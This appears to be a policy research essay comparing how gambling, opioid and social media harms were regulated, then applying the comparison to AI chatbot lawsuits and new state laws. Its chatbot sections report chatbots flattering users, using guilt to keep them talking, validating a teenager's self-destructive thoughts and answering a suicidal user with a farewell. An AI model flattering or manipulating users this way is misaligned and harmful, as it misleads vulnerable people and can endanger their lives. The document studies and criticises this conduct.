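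The European Union has no Section 230 or First Amendment, and its regulators have targeted the features that Meta's settlement does not change. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to children and mental health. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through endless scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It said that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools and that parents needed too much time and skill to use its parental controls. It suggested that TikTok phase out endless scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendation system.

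TikTok rejected the preliminary finding, which does not oblige it to change anything. It can contest the evidence or offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would regulate addictive design through consumer law and could apply to smaller services that the strictest parts of the Digital Services Act do not cover.

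## Which measures were adopted in the three histories, and why

Meta accepted a daily time limit for American teenagers but kept endless scroll. The gambling and opioid histories are similarly puzzling. Australia refused a $1 maximum bet that its own advisory body had recommended, while Britain cut its maximum stake from £100 to £2. Purdue blamed "abusers" of its opioid for years, then redesigned the pill without being ordered to.

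### Fifteen measures

The table below includes a measure only if somebody proposed it in definite terms and a government, court or company then decided on it. The codes follow these rules:

- The framing is the one the measure relies on, whatever its supporters believed.
- A measure cuts revenue from the heaviest users ("yes") if it would bind most of them without their consent. "Partly" means that it reaches only some of them, such as minors or people who sign up.
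- "Adopted" means that the measure took effect roughly as proposed, even if someone later reversed it. "Weakened" means that only a milder version or a substitute took effect, and "refused" means that no version did.

An asterisk marks a code that a reasonable person could dispute.

| Measure | Framing | Who must change | Cuts revenue from heaviest users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 maximum bet, Australia | Product | Machine makers, venues | Yes | Refused |
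| Mandatory pre-commitment, Australia | Product* | Machine makers, venues, gamblers | Yes | Weakened |
| Card with binding loss limits, Tasmania | Product | Venues, gamblers | Yes | Weakened |
| Self-exclusion registers, Australia | User | Gamblers, venues, betting companies | Partly | Adopted |
| Removal of slot machines, Norway | Product | Private operators | Yes | Adopted |
| £2 maximum stake, Britain | Product | Betting shops | Yes | Adopted |
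| Crush-resistant OxyContin, US | Product | Purdue | Partly* | Adopted |
| Prescription databases, US | User* | Patients, doctors | Partly | Adopted |
| Limits on opioid doses, US | Product* | Doctors, patients | Yes | Adopted* |
| Opioid settlements, US | Product | Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies | No | Adopted |
| Wide access to methadone and buprenorphine, US | User | Governments, insurers, doctors | No | Weakened* |
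| Parental controls on social media | User | Parents | Partly | Adopted |
| Two-hour limit for teenagers, Meta | Product | Meta | Partly* | Adopted |
| No endless scroll or personalized feed by default for teenagers, Meta | Product | Meta | Partly* | Weakened |
| No accounts for under-16s, Australia | Product* | Platforms | Partly* | Adopted |

Some of the asterisks matter more than others. The CDC withdrew its dose thresholds in 2022, so they could also fairly be coded "weakened." Congress made buprenorphine easier to prescribe that year, but most people who need it still go without. The outcome for endless scroll covers only the American settlement. Shahid (2026) reports in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* that the European Commission preliminarily found in July 2026 that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached EU law.

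The table has no row for jobs or housing, so the comparison cannot show how social remedies fare. Dasgupta and colleagues recommended economic development as a response to opioids, but in general terms, so legislatures had no specific programme to accept or refuse.

The framing alone predicts little. Decision-makers adopted three of the four user measures and seven of the eleven product measures.

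### Revenue from the heaviest users

Revenue explains adoption slightly better. Three of the six measures that would clearly cut revenue from the heaviest users passed, compared with seven of the other nine. If revenue made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 29% of the time. Counting the endless scroll measure as a clear cut to revenue, on the ground that Meta would have had to rebuild its most profitable feature, lowers that figure to 10%. Counting the two-hour limit that way instead raises it to 43%. The result depends too much on how single measures are classified to show whether revenue mattered, and the measures are not a random sample.

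The details of particular cases are better evidence. Shahid notes that Meta agreed to tighten the daily limit to one hour only if its rivals accept similar rules. According to Bansal and Hendrix, this condition can lapse if a new app attracts at least five million teenagers for 30 minutes a day over four months. Meta evidently expected to lose users if it adopted strict limits.

In Australia, binding limits on gambling machines passed where one disgraced company bore the cost. *Economic Exploitation, Ineffective Regulations, and a Misguided Trial* (MacDonald and Morris, 2026) describes a card that everyone who plays the machines at Perth's casino, the only venue in Western Australia that has them, has needed since 1 December 2025. The card caps play at 12 hours a day and 28 hours a week, and a player who wants a higher loss limit has to wait seven days. Victoria's only mandatory scheme also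 covers a single casino. Crown runs both casinos, and official inquiries had found it unfit to hold either licence. New South Wales, which has about 90,000 machines spread across pubs, clubs and casinos, chose voluntary accounts.

The patents on Purdue's new pill protected OxyContin from generic copies, so the change probably helped the company's revenue overall. It looks like an exception because Purdue chose to lose some sales to people who crushed its tablets, but a company's total revenue is a better guide to what it will accept than its revenue from heavy users.

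### What Norway and Britain had in common

The measures in Norway and Britain are harder to explain, because both took large sums from an established industry. Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in 2001, run by more than 100 private operators (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021, *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*). The operators challenged the state monopoly at all three levels of the Norwegian courts and lost.

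In *Money over misery*, Jensen compares Norway with Denmark, which chose liberal rules. He concludes that policymakers put reducing addiction first "only when the state itself is not directly benefitting from the activity". Norway's reforms in the early 1990s had accidentally cut the state off from the machines' revenue, so it had little to lose by removing them. Rossow et al. add that media coverage of gambling problems and compensation for revenue lost under the monopoly may have made the restrictions politically possible.

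The British government did receive a share of the machine revenue, but it arranged a replacement. Its original announcement, *Government to cut Fixed Odds Betting Terminals maximum stake*, linked the £2 limit to a higher tax on online gaming. The law firm CMS reported a rumour that the Treasury had resisted the cut until it secured that tax. Machine taxes were also a relatively small source of revenue for Britain, according to *Machine games duty and fixed odds betting terminals* by the OBR, the official budget forecaster. Australian states depend on them much more.

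These cases suggest a narrower explanation, that a government will restrict a profitable product if it earns little from it or can replace the lost revenue. Norway counts partly against even this explanation, because the state kept strict loss limits after its own company took over the market. So does Australia's federal government, which was afraid of losing seats rather than tax revenue.

### How politicians portray the people affected

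Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argue that officials treat groups according to their political power and their public image. Power here includes votes, wealth and readiness to mobilize. The two political scientists describe four types:

- Advantaged groups, such as business and the elderly, are powerful and have a good image. They receive more benefits than policy goals can justify, and officials prefer to let them regulate themselves.
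- Contenders, such as the rich and big unions, are powerful but have a poor image. Officials like measures that seem to burden them but have little effect.
- Dependents, such as children, have a good image but little power. They tend to get sympathy, information and rules for their own good, and not much money.
- Deviants, such as criminals and drug addicts, have neither power nor a good image. They get punishment, and even help often comes with compulsion.

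Schneider and Ingram's account fits much of the opioid history. Doctors cut off patients they suspected of seeking drugs, while treatment stayed scarce. Schneider and Ingram also observed that groups in this position mostly gain benefits through the courts, and lawsuits produced the largest new fund for opioid treatment. The strictest social media rules apply to minors, whom Schneider and Ingram would class as dependents.

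An image can also change. Tasmania's government spoke of gamblers' free choice when it deferred the card. Matt Hancock, the British minister in charge of gambling policy in 2018, said that betting terminals "prey on some of the most vulnerable in society". Australian clubs kept a good image by talking about junior sport. They also argued that limits would not help problem gamblers. Schneider and Ingram expect popular businesses to respond this way, by denying that a rule will have the promised effect or by naming another group as a better target.

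The theory's label "deviants" cannot explain a harsh policy toward gamblers if an analyst chose the label because the policy was harsh. Robert Lieberman called the theory circular in an exchange with the two political scientists, *Social Construction (Continued)*. They replied that they wanted to understand how images shape policy, which then shapes how citizens see themselves and take part in politics. Measuring a group's image before the decision would best answer the objection. Kreitzer and Smith (2018) point out in *Reproducible and Replicable* that, 25 years after the theory appeared, nobody had systematically tested where the public places different groups.

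Measures aimed at a minority of users passed only slightly more often than the others. By a generous count, seven of the fifteen measures covered only minors, addicted people or people who sought drugs from several doctors. Five of those seven passed, as did five of the other eight. How users are portrayed seems to affect a measure's form more than its chances of passing. A legislature that wants to act on social media will probably start with children, but the change to the feed failed even though it covered only teenagers.

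### Internal documents and legal limits

Damaging internal documents preceded the opioid settlements and Meta's settlement, but they played no comparable part in the gambling measures, which came from legislatures. A strict rule therefore doesn't require such documents. They also aren't enough to produce one, since Purdue kept selling OxyContin after its guilty plea in 2007, and opioid companies paid far more once thousands of governments had sued.

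Lawsuits also tend to lead to payments more readily than to redesign. The Meta settlement is the main exception. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) understood it to be the largest state consumer protection settlement outside tobacco. Its size probably reflects the penalties Meta might have faced at trial and what the documents contained.

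What the law permits mostly determines how a measure is adopted, rather than whether it is. American law made it hard to force time limits on Meta, so the states obtained them by consent. Australian law allowed a $1 bet limit, but the government refused to adopt one.

Australia did not need a lawsuit or leaked documents to adopt its age ban. The ban covered children, and the government had no share in the platforms' revenue. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). But the ban faces two constitutional challenges, which the High Court heard in November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the ban violates an implied freedom of political communication, as McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia's highest court hears challenges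 to social media ban for children*. Reddit objects on grounds of privacy and political expression, and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

### Cars, video games and tobacco

All three histories ended in regulation or liability, which makes them a biased sample. If a high-revenue industry defeats every proposal, its product may never become a famous case, and the sample will then understate how much revenue affects whether measures are adopted. The sample also omits public alarms that turned out to be mistaken. A success, a failure and a compromise from other industries reduce this bias slightly.

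In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that car manufacturers blamed drivers for injuries that better design could prevent. The following year Congress let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. The US road safety regulator later estimated that safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The economist Sam Peltzman objected in 1975 that people drive more dangerously in safer cars, but later research generally found that this offsets only part of the benefit. The standards applied to every manufacturer and did not require anyone to drive less, so the industry kept most of its core revenue. The user framing still had a role, because only about one driver in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s, before states began to require it.

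The attempt to restrict violent video games had the opposite result. California banned their sale to minors in 2005. The law covered a sympathetic minority and did not restrict sales to adults, so two of the candidate explanations would have predicted success. The Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The majority held that games are protected speech and found that the psychological studies showed at best a correlation between playing and small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes afterward. It also found that cartoons had similar effects. The manufacturers had a financial interest in denying that games cause violence, but they were probably right that the state had not shown it.

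The 1998 tobacco settlement lies between the two. Besides paying the states, cigarette manufacturers agreed to stop advertising on billboards and public transport and to limit sports sponsorship, as Shahid recounts. They also raised prices, which discourages smoking, but cigarettes stayed on sale. The annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so the states that had sued gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke. Meta's payments to the states avoid that conflict of interest because they do not depend on how much time teenagers spend on its apps.

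### Measures that passed and measures that worked

Norway's removal of its machines succeeded politically and, at first, in practice. Engebø and colleagues, one of whom works for the Norwegian gambling regulator, used surveys of 28,251 people.

| Had taken part in the past year | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or the state's replacement terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% |
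| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% |

Even if former machine players accounted for the whole rise in play in bingo halls and on foreign websites, that would offset only about 7% of the fall in machine play (1.2 ÷ 17.2). However, more than nine in ten machine players also played other games, and these figures do not measure whether they spent more on those. Response rates were also low, at about 10% in June 2010.

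Other measures were adopted but achieved little. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that most Australians aged 10 to 15 still use the platforms the age ban covers, and that the ban had no significant effect on their use of AI chatbots. Crush-resistant OxyContin reduced misuse of the drug but probably moved many people to heroin.

The evidence for methadone and buprenorphine is good, but access to them is poor. The $1 bet limit reduced losses in a trial but never became law. Even good help for gamblers has limited reach, because only about 15% of Australian problem gamblers seek it, according to a Productivity Commission estimate that Thomas cites in a briefing for the federal parliament.

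A list of adopted measures shows what was politically possible. Judging AI companies or governments by how many chatbot safeguards they announce could therefore be misleading.

### Predictions for AI safeguards

The following predictions apply the surviving explanations to AI from 2025 to the end of 2028. Part of the AI record from 2025 and 2026 was already known when the predictions were made, so a match with events after December 2026 should count for more than a match with earlier events.

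| | Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Binding limits on chatbot use will cover only minors more often than they cover adults | At least half of new binding limits cover adults |
| 2 | Companies will offer warnings, helplines and parental controls before they restrict their heaviest adult users | Most leading companies cap heavy adult use for safety reasons before they offer those milder measures |
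| 3 | Major safety redesigns will more often follow lawsuits or leaked documents than published research alone | Most such redesigns come with no related lawsuit or leak in the previous year |
| 4 | Governments that rely on AI companies for growth or tax revenue will weaken proposed rules unless something offsets the expected loss | Most such governments adopt strict rules as proposed, with no offset |
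| 5 | American courts will uphold rules about how a chatbot works more often than rules about what it may say | Courts uphold rules about speech at least as often |
| 6 | Injuries that people can trace to one product will lead to more binding safeguards than harms with many sources, such as job losses | Harms with many sources lead to at least as many |
| 7 | Fewer than 10% of eligible users or families will turn on a typical optional safeguard | Independent data show that 10% or more do so for most such tools |

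The seventh prediction has the most direct support. MacDonald and Morris report that players used Victoria's voluntary limits in less than 1% of gambling sessions. Only about 2% of Snap's American teenage accounts were linked to its parental tools.

The fourth and sixth are the least secure. The fourth is uncertain because AI companies' value to a government lies partly in investment and military strength, which are harder to measure than gambling tax revenue. The sixth rests on how product liability law works, because the table contains no social remedy. It could fail if job losses anger enough voters, since a legislature can act without proving which company caused them.

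## Chatbots treated as defective products

Companion chatbots, which people use for sustained personal or emotional conversation, are an early test of several of these predictions. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people treat as a confidant. Since 2024, bereaved families and state governments have sued both companies, mostly by applying the product framing to software that generates its own text.

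### The alleged defects

One complaint is that chatbots flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and because people like to hear that they are right, this training can reward agreement over accuracy. Sycophancy could do far more damage to someone who suspects his family of plotting against him than to someone asking about a cake recipe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the updated model praised obviously bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

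Plaintiffs also object to simulated emotion. A chatbot can produce messages expressing love or loneliness, and a lonely teenager may act on them whether or not the chatbot feels anything. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard studied 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps and found that more than a third of the chatbots' replies used a tactic such as guilt to keep the user talking.

Harmful replies are more likely in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 100 is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

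The most serious allegations concern suicidal users. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell when Zane Shamblin indicated, at about 4 a.m., that it was time to end his life.

### How common the failures are

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a typical week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

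Calvert (2026) reports in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the company warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. If its method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes.

These figures also count distressed people rather than bad replies. To measure replies, OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower. However, OpenAI designed the test and decided what counted as a good answer, and even the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

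In an independent test in 2025, researchers led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research institute, asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The test used single questions and models that the companies have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about the long conversations in the lawsuits.

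### Whether they cause harm

The best experimental evidence concerns flattery. Stanford computer scientists found that chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it, and more certain they were right. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

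That last result supports the market version of the structural framing, because a company that removes flattery on its own may lose users to a rival. OpenAI faced some of this pressure in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

The evidence on loneliness is weaker. In a four-week trial, OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Surveys of social media have the same problem.

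No study has shown that chatbots increase the number of suicides. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect, so a collection of cases cannot show that it raised the total. Stable national statistics cannot show that it is safe either, because a 1% increase would mean 720 more deaths a year spread over many countries, too few to notice in the totals.

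Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, depressed participants' symptoms fell by 51% on average, considerably more than those of people on a waiting list. But a chatbot that prevents more suicides than it causes can still have a defective design if a feasible change would have prevented some of the suicides it caused.

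### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company, its two founders and Google.

Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service, and that the First Amendment protected users' right to receive the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app's design features as a product, but not the ideas expressed through it, and said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that she later denied a request for an early appeal of the ruling.

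Her distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to missing age checks but hard to apply to flattery. Snap built the Speed Filter and users wrote the posts, so a judge could consider the filter separately from what users posted. A chatbot's flattery results from its training and consists entirely of words.

A plaintiff may also struggle to identify an alternative design, according to National Law Review, because nobody programs a chatbot's individual replies and even its developers cannot say exactly why it produced one word rather than another. I think this matters less than it seems to, because a plaintiff could instead show that two versions of a model, given the same conversations, behave safely at different rates. OpenAI's own comparison of 77% with 91% is evidence of that kind, at least about what was feasible by late 2025.

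The defendants agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, so no jury would decide whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. Calvert quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and the plaintiffs' law firm praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that nobody intervened. Their main legal claim is strict liability, on the grounds that ChatGPT was a product less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

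OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. This legal defence relies on the user framing, and it is weak by itself because California manufacturers must answer for uses they can reasonably foresee, as the 1978 case over Ray Barker's loader established. OpenAI could easily foresee that a 16-year-old would use ChatGPT without asking his parents.

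OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. According to Calvert, the company points to Adam's existing problems and says that ChatGPT refused many of his requests and directed him to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times. If so, the safeguard worked as designed, and Adam might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But the referrals also support his parents' case, since software that had detected a danger more than 100 times could have ended the conversation or alerted somebody. Whether either step would have helped him is uncertain, because a person in crisis may feel abandoned if a conversation stops, and the possibility of an alert can deter someone from confiding at all.

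### A product or a "software-based service"

By early 2026, so many people had sued OpenAI in California that the courts grouped the cases. Judge Stephen Murphy signed the Superior Court's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), on 3 February. The group contains twelve cases, according to National Law Review. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts.

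The proceeding is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, but in its filings OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service". If the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims could fail. The negligence claims could survive, as they did against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, where Judge Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products. The families would then have to show that OpenAI was careless, which would make its internal documents more important.

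Rulings so far have mostly been procedural:

- In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. He reasoned that the parallel state cases would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
- The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before his former girlfriend sued, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.
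- OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Neither April ruling decided whether ChatGPT is defective or whether it caused a death.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

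Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. They cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent.

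This approach worked against Meta in New Mexico, and it lets the states avoid the causation question that complicates the Raines' case. But a company can fix a deceptive statement by withdrawing it, without changing the product, so a state that wants a redesign will need a settlement, as with Meta, or an unusually broad court order.

The complaints also cover a very wide range of alleged harms, including bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Flattery and tax errors have different causes and remedies, and some of these allegations will probably prove much weaker than others.

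### What three laws require

Legislators have moved faster than the courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. California's two laws and New York's show how much legislators' demands have grown. The details of California's second law, SB 1119, come from the text published by the news organization CalMatters (2026).

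| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 2025 | 10 September 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
| Main duties start | January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Whom it protects | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| What a company must do | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, keep a protocol for suicidal users, and remind minors every three hours to take a break | Assess and reduce risks to children, limit their time by default, restrain listed behaviours and submit to audits | Keep about a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" away from minors |

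A company could comply with most of SB 243 by adding notices and referrals to its existing product. SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, regulates the product's design. By default, a child can use one company's chatbots for one hour per session and two hours a day in total, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations, subject to some exceptions. Only a parent can change these settings.

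SB 1119 also requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. Existing chatbots must have their first independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years after that.

The crisis rule in California's chatbot law is looser than press reports suggested. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat, it can choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that a company must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A separate rule about telling parents applies after the company has sent a crisis notice, or when it knows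 that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

New York prohibits certain chatbot features for children, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy, and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions, opinions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data or the closure of the chatbot.

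The difference between a ban and a duty to take reasonable measures matters a great deal for software that behaves unpredictably. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day with children and flatters in 0.1% of them, it flatters in 1,000 conversations a day. A company with good safeguards could still comply with California's duty, but on a literal reading it would violate New York's ban every day, so much depends on how the attorney general enforces the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which leaves doubt about where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, it may be unclear whether a chatbot that calls a child's essay excellent is flattering her or assessing the essay accurately.

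Levy reports that Congress had done little to regulate AI by late October. Senators introduced two relevant bills in 2025. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, which would settle OpenAI's argument about services.

### Industry's part in the bills

California's first law, SB 243, lost support among child safety groups after amendments, while the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, went from opposing it to supporting it, according to CalMatters (2025). James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the result "heavily watered down" and "basically a Nothing Burger", as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports.

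His group preferred AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it was so broad that it might stop minors from using the technology at all, and promised a new bill the following year. EPIC, a privacy group, said the vetoed bill contained more substantial limits. A weaker measure thus replaced a stronger one, but this was not a clear case of deflection, because Newsom did not blame the users. Demand for regulation also continued after SB 243, and California passed SB 1119 within a year, which counts against the idea that small remedies reliably displace larger ones.

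Between the two laws, OpenAI tried to write the rules through a ballot measure. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their competing measures into one, with age checks, parental controls and a ban on simulated romance with children. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to the process, and the two sponsors halted the effort. SB 1119 built on the merged measure's framework.

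The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of trade associations, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Legislators amended the bill to require audits every two years instead of every year. The attorney general would receive a summary of each audit and could get the full report only for cause, and the attorney general's office would no longer publish an annual report. Legislators also removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. They tightened the bill in other ways, extending a ban on push notifications from certain hours to the whole day and adding romantic interest and claims of emotion to the list of behaviours.

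Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly tried to contact Newsom before the bill passed. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether he had influenced any changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week. OpenAI urged Newsom to sign, and in its letter praised the bill for recognizing that "AI is not social media" and for preserving responsible uses of memory.

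Google's role was more visible in other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. All closely resembled a new law in Oregon, but with narrower coverage:

- Five of the six exempted chatbots inside another service, which could spare Google and Meta much of the burden.
- All limited victims' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.
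- All narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a minor. Arizona's rules for children covered only minors who held an account.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Safety advocates thought the provisions on minors were too easy to evade, but his group objected that Hawaii's version could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. That is a real drawback, as the dispute over Meta's age estimates showed. But privacy does not explain the exemption for chatbots inside another service,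 since checking users' ages poses the same problems for a chatbot inside a search engine as for a separate app.

The similar wording and Google's support suggest coordination, though legislators often copy one another. The sponsor of Colorado's bill told The Colorado Sun that it drew on laws in several states. Nobody had yet registered to lobby against it, which is unusual for a bill said to threaten an industry.

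### Voluntary safeguards

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent with a linked account can set quiet hours, switch off memory and receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI later began predicting users' ages from their behaviour, and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, two weeks before the legislature passed SB 1119. Character.AI went further in November 2025 by ending open-ended conversations for under-18s.

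There is little evidence about whether these measures reduce harm. OpenAI's published tests measure a model's replies, not their effects on users. Parental controls work only if parents know about them and teenagers stay logged in. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got around OpenAI's controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Crisis referrals can help someone who is ready to call, but Adam Raine reportedly received more than 100 before he died by suicide.

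Withdrawing a model is the one voluntary measure that requires no action from users or parents. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that percentage was of 800 million users, it represented 800,000 people, probably including many of those most attached to the model. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing these users before and after the change, but only OpenAI has the data.

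### What adults get

Shamblin was 23, and several of the other people in the lawsuits were also adults. California requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot is AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Adults also get the children's protections, including the time limits, if a company chooses not to determine its users' ages. Few companies are likely to make that choice, because it would restrict their paying customers.

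In October 2025, OpenAI said it would loosen its rules to allow "even more, like erotica for verified adults" once it had better age checks. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, accused it of "usage-maxxing" in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The two policies are consistent if the company sees age as the main risk. Many adults would resent a chatbot that cut them off after two hours, and they have a stronger claim than children to decide for themselves. But a delusion can develop at any age, and an adult in the middle of one is less able to notice that the chatbot is flattering him.

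### The predictions so far

Five of the seven predictions concern safeguards on chatbots. None has failed, though two remain untested.

| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Binding limits will mostly cover only minors | Held: the limits in SB 1119 and New York's law are for under-18s |
| 2. Companies will offer milder measures before they restrict heavy adult users | Held: OpenAI added referrals and parental controls, with no safety cap on adults' time |
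| 3. Major redesigns will more often follow lawsuits or leaks than research alone | Held, on a weak test |
| 5. Courts will uphold rules about how a chatbot works more often than rules about what it may say | Untested |
| 7. Fewer than 10% of eligible people will turn on a typical optional safeguard | Untested, for lack of independent data on use |

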